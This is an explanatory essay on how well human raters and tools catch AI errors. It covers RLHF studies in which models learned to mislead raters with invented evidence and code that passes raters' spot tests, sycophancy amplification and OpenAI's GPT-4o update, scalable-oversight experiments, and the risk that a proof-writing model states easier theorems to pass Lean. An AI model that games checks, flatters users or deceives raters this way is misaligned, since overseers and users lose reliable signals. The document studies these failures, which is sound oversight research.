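Hosking and colleagues measured the effect of style more directly in their experiment with cautious and assertive answers. The table compares the share of answers in which crowd workers marked a factual error with the share in which the researchers found one.

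| Tone | Errors marked by crowd workers | Errors found by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found more errors in assertive answers, while the workers marked fewer. The researchers checked only 300 answers across five styles, or about 60 per style, so the increase they found could be partly due to chance. But the gap between the workers' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% is much too large to be chance. The workers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they still missed around nine in ten of the errors in assertive answers. A model trained to avoid the errors these workers marked would learn to sound more certain.

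Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, tested whether better-qualified raters judge answers better. They had GPT-4 write deliberately flawed answers to 40 general questions, and edited the answers where necessary. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The raters were 377 crowd workers and 20 "experts", who had at least a master's degree and had attended two tutorials on the criteria. Neither group specialized in the subjects, and the questions didn't require it.

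Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used for ranking chess players, in which a difference between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. The ratings imply these win rates, with a tie counting as half a win:

| Comparison | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer beats one with major errors, both about 100 words | 59% | 83% |
| Correct 50-word answer beats 100-word answer with major errors | 42% | 69% |

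So the crowd would usually prefer a long answer full of serious mistakes to a short correct one. Asking about accuracy alone didn't help, since the long correct answer's win rate over the long wrong one was then only 54% with the crowd, compared with 78% with the experts.

The experts' advantage may have come from the tutorials or greater effort rather than their education. The crowd had to spend at least 20 seconds on each pair, and some workers may have spent little more. The experts also compared only 200 pairs, so their figures are rough.

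### An experiment with questions and programs

Unlike these studies, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model on approval for two tasks and asked people to judge it before and after, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

In the first, Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. Each question had two possible answers, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The researchers trained two versions. The "task-specific" version's reward model learned from people's judgments of arguments about similar questions. The "general" version's reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one.

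In the second task, a DeepSeek model wrote Python programs to solve difficult problems. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem, an average of 34 tests. The researchers didn't have enough human judgments to train a reward model, so they used a simple rule that imitated raters. In a pilot study, raters had tried an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the rule rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. The correlation between the rule's verdicts and a rater's was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two raters.

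For the questions, the final judges were 35 native English speakers hired through Upwork, a website for freelancers. Most said they were teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them. For the programs, the judges were ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run the code. The researchers had tried out more people and dropped those who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model. They also paid more for correct judgments. For each task, the raters judged outputs for 250 questions or problems without knowing whether the model had produced them before or after RLHF.

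| Training | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three. If it had stayed exactly the same, the table would also show how much approval of wrong outputs rose. Raters make errors by approving wrong outputs or rejecting correct ones. With accuracy fixed, approving one more correct output means rejecting one fewer, so adding the rise in approval to the rise in errors cancels out any change for correct outputs and counts the newly approved wrong ones twice. Half the sum is therefore the rise in approved wrong outputs. For programs, it is about 14 points, which is the whole rise in approval. For the task-specific version,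 it is 10.8 points, which is more than the whole rise, so under this assumption raters must have approved fewer correct answers than before.

The raters' explanations suggest how this happened. Both the original and the trained models invented evidence, but the trained models' inventions were more relevant and their arguments more consistent. One rater accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of statistics the model had made up. The trained models' programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on running tests. In one case, the original model's program passed 58% of the full set of tests but failed the first one a rater tried. The trained model's program passed only 27%, including every test the rater wrote.

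The raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. The researchers could not easily replace them with software either. A detector that reads a model's internal activity did little better than guessing on these programs, although it had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it.

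Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actually being correct. Accuracy rose, and the false positive rate increased much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the effect.

### What these raters' approval was worth

Working out how far an approval multiplied the odds that an output was correct takes the approval rate for correct outputs as well as the false positive rate. It follows from the raters' error rate:

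error rate = accuracy × (1 − approval rate for correct outputs) + (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate

Two assumptions are necessary. The first is that half the answers and 35% of the programs were correct, both before and after training. These figures come from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), who re-examined the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They put the general version's accuracy at about 52% before training and 50% after, and measured 35% for the original programming model. The second assumption is that the false positive rate was the same for all wrong outputs, although Wen and colleagues measured it only where both the original and the trained model were wrong.

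| Training | Stage | Approved if correct | Approved if wrong | Odds multiplied by | Share of approved outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | Before | 55% | 41% | 1.35 | 57% |
| Questions, task-specific | After | 48% | 65% | 0.74 | 42% |
| Questions, general | Before | 65% | 47% | 1.39 | 58% |
| Questions, general | After | 74% | 70% | 1.05 | 51% |
| Programs | Before | 66% | 30% | 2.21 | 54% |
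| Programs | After | 58% | 48% | 1.22 | 40% |

These estimates are rough. The changes in approval they imply differ from the measured changes by two to seven points, so the assumptions can't be exactly right.

Even so, approval lost most or all of its value as evidence. For the task-specific version, the factor fell below 1, which means that answers the raters approved were less likely to be correct than answers they rejected. The raters' raw error rate was 58.5%, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. With 250 questions, the margin of error is about six points, so the raters may have been only slightly worse than a coin. But a developer who looked only at approval would have concluded that all three models had improved.

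### Cut stories and a reward model that never saw them

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally wanted to build on this experiment. When they ran its code for the general version, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They also found that their trained models chose a single letter about 98% of the time, A for some models and B for others.

The code turned out to cut each passage off after about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages and check whether the shortened one still contained enough information to settle the question. In 86–88% of cases it did not. The model given the shortened passages usually had no way to work out the answer, so it could do little better than guess and defend its guess.

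The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the passage. They could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. Chandna and colleagues say the paper never mentions this. An appendix table lists the reward models' inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the answering model's inputs, so readers could hardly have noticed the problem.

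They then ran a corrected version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but restored the shortened passages and the uninformed reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. The full passage therefore explains most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline may have depended partly on the older model or other details of the setup.

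The programming task had a milder form of the same problem. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense code, which is harder for a rater to follow.

Wen's team replied that the restrictions were deliberate, because people with only a few minutes can't check a long passage, and said that judges in earlier research had not seen the full text either. They also argued that developers with less computing power than the leading companies commonly cut long inputs. They stood by their claim that the deception was unintended. Chandna and colleagues answered that the judges in the earlier research had other information to help them.

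The reply is only partly convincing. Raters with three minutes can still look up a quotation or read the relevant paragraph, and Wen's raters had the passage in front of them. A reward model without the passage is a much worse judge than a hurried person. A developer also has no reason to train a model on questions it can't answer.

### How much of the result survives

Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three set-ups and measured the model's accuracy. They did not repeat the human study, the task-specific version or the full programming experiment. Wen's raters approved more wrong answers from the trained models, and the critique does not cast doubt on that measurement. But it does undermine the claim that ordinary RLHF caused the change, at least for the questions.

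The programming result is more reliable, because most of the problem descriptions were complete and a rule that checks two easy tests is reasonably similar to raters who check two or three. But no one has rerun the experiment with full descriptions and a higher length limit, so it is hard to say how much of the effect would remain.

For the questions, the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that training can make a model sound more convincing even when it can't find the right answer and its judge can't recognize one. Van Meegeren likewise had to satisfy only the checks that Bredius could make. Real developers can end up in a similar position without any bug, for instance by training a model on legal questions that neither it nor the raters can answer.

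The corrected run doesn't test that situation, because its reward model could read the whole passage. It also doesn't show that people became better at catching mistakes. Suppose raters judged the 72% accurate model as badly as they judged Wen's general version after training, approving 74% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones. About 73% of the answers they approved would be correct. Users would be much better off than with Wen's model, but almost none of the improvement would come from the raters.

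There is other evidence that training can increase both satisfaction and misleading language. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. Afterwards, more than 80% of its responses got a perfect satisfaction score of 5, an increase of 48%. On one of the study's benchmarks, the model also produced substantially more empty rhetoric, vague weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements).

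### How a slight bias grows

Raters can also reward a model for agreeing with them. This can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's belief even when the belief is false or unwise. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) found sycophancy in all five leading AI assistants it tested. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out mathematically when RLHF makes it worse.

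Their starting point is the ideal result of the last step of RLHF:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

When training pushes hard toward high rewards, a mild preference among raters can become something the model does almost every time. The number β measures how hard training pushes. Suppose a user holds a false belief, and the original model agrees with it 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time. Raters choose the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. A reward model that learned this preference would score agreeing answers about 0.41 higher, because e^0.41 is about 60/40, or 1.5. If all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power of β. The model will then agree 39% of the time when β is 1, 76% when β is 5 and 96% when β is 10.

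Sycophancy generally increases if answers that agree with the user are overrepresented among the highest-reward answers. As β grows, the top scores count for more. A model that almost never agrees with false beliefs before training will change little, because this kind of training can only make existing answers more or less common.

The average reward can also be misleading. Suppose that correcting answers all score 0, while one agreeing answer in ten scores 3 and the rest score −1. The average agreeing answer scores −0.6, so training seems likely to reduce agreement. With β at 0.1, agreement falls from 30% to 29%. With β at 1, it rises to 50%, because the few agreeing answers that score 3 become much more common. A developer who tested the model after light training would see a small improvement and might reasonably expect more training to reduce agreement further.

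Shapira and colleagues also ran experiments with several models and several ways of introducing bias. Rewards that favoured agreement were common, and they changed the models' behaviour in every set-up. The researchers propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level. But someone still has to know which of the users' beliefs are false, and on a specialized subject that may take an expert.

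### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's main model, used by hundreds of millions of people. The new version, which OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025, flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

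The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thinks the user feedback probably made this worse, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. This was the company's early assessment, not the result of a controlled experiment.

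Users' feedback differs from paid contractors' ratings because a contractor usually judges an answer to somebody else's question, while a ChatGPT user judges an answer about their own plan, poem or quarrel. This makes it hard for users to notice flattery, and they may enjoy it if they do. Chandna and colleagues make the same distinction, and accept that training on users' feedback has misled people in practice. The GPT-4o case is therefore weak evidence about what happens when developers train on paid raters' judgments.

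OpenAI had three kinds of evidence before the release. Its automated tests generally looked good, though none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Experienced model designers also talk to each new model to see whether it behaves as OpenAI intends, and some of them said this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

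OpenAI released the update because users responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision. The expert testers had sensed a problem that didn't show in the numbers, but none of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so it might have looked harder if a tester had used the word.

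### Who can stop a release

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI changed its rules on whose judgment could block a release. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons not to launch, as it already did with other safety risks. It also committed to blocking a model over poor qualitative signals, such as testers' impressions, even if trials with users went well. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, and planned to let some users try certain models early and give direct feedback.

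The new rule gives experts' opinions more weight than they had in April. Whether that weight is right depends on how often testers feel uneasy about models that turn out to be fine, and one famous failure can't show that. Suppose one update in ten has a serious problem, and testers object to 80% of the bad updates and 20% of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would object to 8 bad ones and 18 good ones. Blocking all 26 would hold back more than two good updates for every bad one.

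That may be worth accepting. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, and a delay of a few days would have done them little harm. But a company under pressure to ship would soon be tempted to ignore testers who were wrong two times out of three. Their objections would be easier to act on if each one led to a specific test. In April, someone could have asked the testers for the conversations that had bothered them, then checked whether the new model agreed with users' bad ideas more often than the old one.

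## Checking research reports, exam questions and proofs

Almost anyone can recognize flattery once they think to look for it, but other faults are much harder to find. A research report can contain hundreds of claims that rest on papers the rater has never read, and a proof can depend on mathematics that few people understand. Raters who check this kind of work need help, such as a search engine, a chance to question the model, or a program that checks each step.

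One way to measure whether the help works is to compare the rater with someone who accepts every answer from the model, and who is therefore right exactly as often as the model is. If a rater with help does no better than that, the rater is not providing the check that the developer paid for.

### Specialist questions and a search engine

*GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people with web access can answer science questions outside their field. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote difficult multiple-choice questions. Other specialists in the same field answered them, and so did highly skilled people from outside it, who could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average. The outsiders got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The specialists got 65%, or 74% excluding clear mistakes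 that they recognized afterwards.

With the same correction for lucky guesses as in the Dennett experiment, the outsiders knew the answers to about 12% of the questions and the specialists to about 53%. Half an hour with the scientific literature did very little for the outsiders, who lacked the background to use it. They would presumably have done better on ordinary questions, since the researchers wanted ones that people couldn't simply look up.

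### Novices with a model to question

Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to let people judge the work of systems that know more than they do. These methods are hard to test, because if nobody knows more than the system, nobody can tell whether a method worked. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than the participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts mark the results at the end.

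Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simple version at Anthropic, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They used questions with known answers instead of experts. Five people answered 100 exam questions from MMLU, which covers high-school to professional subjects. Another five answered 100 questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. They had five minutes per question, which made them about as rushed as the raters Wen and colleagues hired. Participants could question a chatbot however they liked, but it often made mistakes.

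Encouragingly, people who used the chatbot scored up to 36 points higher than they did without it. They also scored about 10 points higher than the chatbot alone, so they did better than they would have by simply accepting its answers.

However, the scores come from only four people per task. Without help, one person in each group did far better than the others (84% against 57% on the exam questions, and 89% against 49% on the stories) and also beat the model. Bowman and colleagues left these two out because the experiment was meant to study people who know less than the model. That makes sense for research on oversight, but a developer who only wanted correct answers would have hired them.

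### Answering what you know and copying the rest

It is possible to beat a model without checking any of its work. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions, answers those, and copies the model's answer to all the others. If the model is right on a share *m* of the copied questions, then:

score = k + (1 − k) × m

The four participants scored 57% on the exam questions, which had four options each. Someone who knew about 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would get the same score. Suppose the model is right 65% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If that person copied the model's answers instead of guessing, they would score 80%, 15 points more than the model. But they would accept every wrong answer the model gave on the questions they copied, so their false positive rate on those questions would be 100%.

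The advantage also shrinks as models improve, so a method that works this way will fail when people need it most. If the model is right 95% of the time, the same person scores 97%, a gain of two points. If the model knows everything the person knows, the gain is zero.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this strategy in the transcripts of Bowman's experiment. On the exam questions, longer conversations led to worse answers, the opposite of what they would have expected if cross-examining the model had helped. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared when Bowman's team repeated the experiment with a stronger model.

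The transcripts don't prove that the questioning was useless, because people probably asked more about the hardest questions, which they were more likely to get wrong anyway. Recchia and colleagues say only that the strategy may explain some of the gain. It can't explain the results in the story task, where participants had no time to read the text and so knew few answers to begin with. Conversation length made no significant difference in the story task.

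### When conversation made answers worse

Recchia's team wrote questions that participants probably couldn't answer, to remove the advantage of prior knowledge. The topics were contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with very few speakers. *Confirmation bias* (2025), the longer version of the paper, describes a first experiment in which 192 people each answered four of these questions, choosing between two options. The researchers had already asked GPT-3.5 the same questions, and they chose each person's four so that it had answered exactly three correctly.

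Participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to GPT-3.5 and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by copying its original answers.

Participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that GPT-3.5 had originally got wrong. In 40 of those cases, they had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer this time. But the overall score implies that participants also missed about 100 questions that the model had originally got right, so their doubts lost them more correct answers than they gained.

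Half the participants first read two arguments by GPT-3.5, one for each answer. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, and did better on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers had not planned that last comparison, so its result is tentative but worth following up.

### Twenty minutes of research

Perhaps these participants had too little time or too little reason to care. For the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers through Upwork and paid them $17.50 for each of 48 questions, spread over several weeks. The topics were much the same as before. For each question, the freelancers:

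1. said how likely they thought each of the two answers was;
2. read an answer by GPT-4, with its reasoning, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time";
3. gave their new probabilities;
4. searched the web for about 20 minutes, without using AI;
5. gave their final probabilities.

GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly. Half the freelancers also got a list of six things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help people check the specific answer they were shown.

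Freelancers with the list averaged 73% and those without it 74%, so neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by always agreeing with GPT-4. The list may even have lowered accuracy, since among the first 67 participants, those who had it did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared among the other 39, who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Experts who reviewed the lists for the questions GPT-4 had answered incorrectly thought that only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

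Most worryingly, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after searching the web to check it, even when the answer was wrong. One wrote that they had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI was right.

### Was their growing confidence a mistake?

That freelancer's reasoning isn't foolish in itself. Suppose someone is 75% sure of an answer before searching for evidence against it. The search has a 40% chance of finding some if the answer is wrong, and a 5% chance of finding something that seems to contradict it if the answer is right. If they find nothing, they should become 83% sure. A careful person will therefore sometimes become more confident in a wrong answer.

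But this shouldn't happen on average. When the same person finds contrary evidence, their confidence should drop to 27%. Across many wrong answers, 60% of searches will raise their confidence to 83% and 40% will cut it to 27%, for an average of about 60%. Anyone who weighs the evidence correctly should, on average, lose confidence in wrong answers by researching them, but the freelancers became more confident.

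This supports Recchia and colleagues' view that the freelancers showed confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and believe evidence that fits what one already thinks. The freelancers may have counted every confirmed detail in GPT-4's reasoning as support for its conclusion. However, GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the questions, and misleading web pages may have been unusually common for those. The freelancers were also somewhat sensitive to the truth, since they moved less strongly toward GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

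### What ten people did without the AI

Recchia's team also paid ten people to research the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, almost the same as everyone else. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers who had GPT-4's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing an AI's answer may therefore help weak researchers and hold back strong ones, by pulling both toward the AI's accuracy. This is only a suggestion, because the group had just ten people and the researchers did not assign them at random.

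Developers could ask people to research a question before they see the AI's answer, then compare the two answers. A rater who has already read the AI's answer can't provide this independent check. Suppose a person working alone is right 73% of the time, the AI is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on about 62% of two-option questions, and the answer they agree on will be right 89% of the time. A developer could accept those answers and send the remaining 38% to an expert. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because some questions are hard for everyone and real mistakes are therefore unlikely to be independent.

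Recchia and colleagues tested simple kinds of help on questions with two possible answers. They did not try more competitive methods, such as a debate over several turns between two copies of a model. They note that the freelancers may have varied in effort, that the lists were mediocre, and that experts might be less prone to the bias than lay people. GPT-4's answers came from a 2023 version. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so it is harder to do better than simply deferring to them.

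The results fit a broader pattern. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred experiments in which people and AI systems worked together. The pair usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but usually did better than either alone when the people were better.

### Specialists checking reports in their own field

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) had specialists check deep research reports, which are long documents with references that an AI agent writes after searching the web. The specialists were PhD students who had published research in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions in their own specialty, AI systems wrote reports in response, and the student chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking.

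The students then judged whether the scientific literature supported about 40 claims from each report. Nearly a quarter of the claims were known-answer items, whose right verdict the researchers already knew and which they had hidden among the others to measure accuracy. Most of these were real sentences that the researchers had altered to make them false. In one report, for example, they changed the share of bacterial cells carrying a gene for antibiotic resistance from about one in 1,000 to one in 300. For another item, they swapped the names of two papers, crediting each with the other's finding.

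The students knew they had to pass hidden tests to get full pay, and they were confident in their verdicts. They got 60.8% of the hidden claims right.

Huang and colleagues then had the students act as auditors. In each of three further rounds, an AI agent checked the same claims. When the agent disagreed with the existing label, the student compared its evidence with the reasons for the label and changed the label only if the agent's case was stronger. Each round used a better agent, starting with a general-purpose agent running on GPT-4.1, then the researchers' own fact-checking agent on the same model, and finally that fact-checking agent running on GPT-5. The students didn't know how good any of the agents were, and the researchers warned them that both the agents and the students themselves had made mistakes.

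After the last round, the labels were right on 90.9% of the hidden claims. Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are much more reliable when they act as auditors than when they label claims alone.

### Ways to score well without checking

Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 were unsupported. The table ranks the students' results alongside the first agent's solo score and the score from giving the same verdict every time.

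| Method | Correct out of 143 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 87 | 60.8% |
| Accepting every verdict of the first agent | 104 | 72.7% |
| Students after auditing the first agent | 115 | 80.4% |
| Marking every claim "unsupported" | 120 | 83.9% |
| Students after auditing the second agent | 122 | 85.3% |
| Students after auditing the third agent | 130 | 90.9% |

A person who marked every claim "unsupported" without reading it would have done far better than the students did alone, and almost as well as they did after two audits. Raters could therefore have improved their scores on this test just by becoming more suspicious. Marking everything "unsupported" would be a terrible way to check a real report, though, because only 27% of the other claims were unsupported.

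The totals put some limits on this explanation. The students alone made 56 mistakes. At most 23 of these could have been rejections of supported claims, since there were only 23. The students must have approved between 33 and 56 of the 120 unsupported claims, a false positive rate of 28–47%. By the end they had made only 13 mistakes, so the rate was at most 11%, and they had become much better at rejecting unsupported claims. Whether they also became too harsh on supported ones depends on how the 13 mistakes divide between the two kinds of claim.

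The comparison with deference is more favourable to the students. Huang and colleagues break down how decisions changed when students audited an agent, and the totals match the first audit:

| Before the audit | Claims | Student right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Student and agent both right | 64 | 64 |
| Only the agent right | 40 | 32 |
| Only the student right | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

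When the student was right and the agent wrong, or the reverse, the student ended up with the right verdict in 51 of 63 cases. Always siding with the agent would have been right in 40. So these raters beat the AI that was helping them, which Recchia's freelancers could not do. However, they never recovered from a mistake they shared with the agent, because no disagreement prompted them to look again.

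The students' contribution to the final 90.9% is harder to determine because the agents were improving too. On the full benchmark, the GPT-5 agent was right 87% of the time by itself. That figure may be too high, since the agent had helped revise the labels used to grade it.

The experiment also had no group that rechecked the claims without an agent. The three audits added about half as much time as the students had spent on the first round, so some of the improvement may have come from that extra time. Each student checked three of the 15 reports, so the results come from only about five people.

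Several things could explain why the students succeeded where the freelancers failed. The students knew the subject, had researched each claim before they saw the agent's verdict, and had two sets of evidence to compare. Nobody had told them that the AI was usually right. An experiment that changed one condition at a time could show which of these mattered. Comparing two sets of evidence may not require knowledge of the subject. Huang and colleagues also had agents audit each other, and each auditor was more accurate than the agent it audited had been alone.

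Adding a second expert may help less than expected. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that people from even a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first expert. This raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

### Criticisms that an expert can check

A model can also point out possible problems and leave an expert to decide whether they are real. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, tested how good such criticisms are. They took 82 papers from Nature and related journals, along with the reports by the journals' own reviewers, and had three AI agents review the same manuscripts. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

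In the agent running on GPT-5.2, 60% of criticisms passed all three tests, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI agents' criticisms raised issues no human reviewer had mentioned. But the AI agents were wrong more often than the best human reviewer. They made mistakes typical of outsiders, such as misunderstanding a subfield's standard methods or treating small problems as serious ones.

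The 60% probably makes the AI look better than it is. The researchers limited the agents to five criticisms per paper. The agents averaged about four, while human reviewers averaged about nine, and a reviewer who makes only their best few points will usually have a higher success rate. The agents also backed up each point with quotations and comments in a set format, which the human reviewers had no reason to follow.

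Several AI reviewers are also less useful than the same number of people. Two AI agents raised the same issue 21% of the time, while two human reviewers did so 3% of the time. If a developer asks three models to look for errors and none finds any, the second and third add less reassurance than they seem to.

Checking a list of specific criticisms is still less work for an expert than checking a whole paper. An expert who reads that a formula will fail under certain conditions can test that one claim. A novice often can't, and may be just as impressed by a mistaken criticism as by a mistaken answer.

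### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers a more complete solution, because a computer can check every step of a proof. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the manuscripts, produced by an unreleased model, on 6 October 2026, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. According to the article, OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, such as a plus instead of a minus.

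No group of raters could quickly read so much specialized work, and the model's failed attempts make the raters' accuracy especially important. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Suppose that it had written a plausible paper on every one and that 372 were sound. Few human referees could promise a false positive rate as low as 1%, but even a referee who achieved that and approved every sound paper would also approve about 36 unsound ones, or one in eleven of the papers approved.

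A proof checker can do much better. The most widely used one for this kind of work is Lean. Leonardo de Moura began it at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct (Computational Complexity, 2026). Someone writes the theorem in Lean's formal language, then writes a proof in which each step follows from definitions, axioms or results already proved. A small core program checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails.

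Take the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. In Lean, an odd number is one that can be written as 2k + 1, where k is a whole number. The proof expands the square and rearranges it into the same form:

(2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1

If a hurried author writes 4k² − 4k + 1 in the middle of the proof, the result still looks like an odd number, and a reader who already believes the theorem might not notice the mistake. Lean will reject the step because the two expressions are not equal. A plausible conclusion and confident writing can mislead human raters, but they don't affect Lean's check.

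Before AI models wrote proofs, mathematicians used proof checkers to settle doubts about their own work. Computational Complexity reports that Thomas Hales wanted to convince the world that he had proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Peter Scholze wanted to be sure himself that one of his results was right.

Translating a proof into Lean used to take people a lot of work, but AI models can now do much of it. According to OpenAI's account of an earlier release of ten results, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model that found the arguments also wrote a Lean version of each one. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes this as a change in how people establish that an AI's result is correct, from having a group of experts read the proof to having a certificate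 that anyone can easily recheck.

However, some of OpenAI's October results did not come with a formal version. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that OpenAI warned that some of these might contain errors.

### What people still have to judge

If Lean accepts a proof, the formal theorem follows from the axioms and anything else the proof assumes. Someone still has to check that the proof assumes nothing improper, which is easy because Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on.

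Checking that the formal theorem means the same thing as the one in the paper is harder. A small difference in a definition can change a theorem's meaning. In Lean, for instance, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 is 0 unless the author specifies a type of number that can be negative. A formula copied exactly from a paper could therefore mean something different in Lean. An author can also include two conditions that can never both be true. Lean will then correctly accept a proof of the theorem, even though the theorem doesn't apply to any case.

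These mistakes matter more when the same model writes the paper, the proof and the formal theorem. A model rewarded in training when Lean accepts its proofs could learn to state an easier theorem than the one in the paper, and Lean would still accept a correct proof of it.

A person can guard against this by reading the formal theorem and the definitions it uses, which are usually far shorter than the proof. They don't have to follow the proof, but they do have to be able to read Lean and know the field well enough to recognize a wrong definition. The program's acceptance of a proof is just as reliable when a novice runs it as when an expert does, but the novice's word that the program has proved the result in the paper is much less reliable.

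Experts also have to decide whether the result matters. Lean will accept a new proof that 2 + 2 = 4 as readily as a solution to a famous problem. Its acceptance doesn't show whether the theorem is new, whether it solves the whole problem or only an easy case, or whether the method will help with anything else. When Timothy Gowers called one AI result "a milestone in AI mathematics" (quoted by noze), he was judging its importance, which a proof checker can't confirm.

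## How to test, choose and weight raters

A company that needs someone to read a formal theorem or rate medical advice often has to choose that person without knowing the subject. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) studied a simple version of this problem, in which a novice has to decide which of two contradicting experts to believe. The novice can't settle the dispute with their own opinions about the subject and has no time to become an expert.

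### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help the novice:

- The experts' arguments. A novice usually can't check the technical claims, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered.
- How many other experts agree with each side.
- What other experts think of the two rivals. Goldman includes degrees and other credentials here, because they show that an institution once judged someone competent.
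- The experts' interests. Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs. Only 5% of the studies that drug companies had sponsored reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those that non-profit organizations had sponsored.
- The experts' track records.

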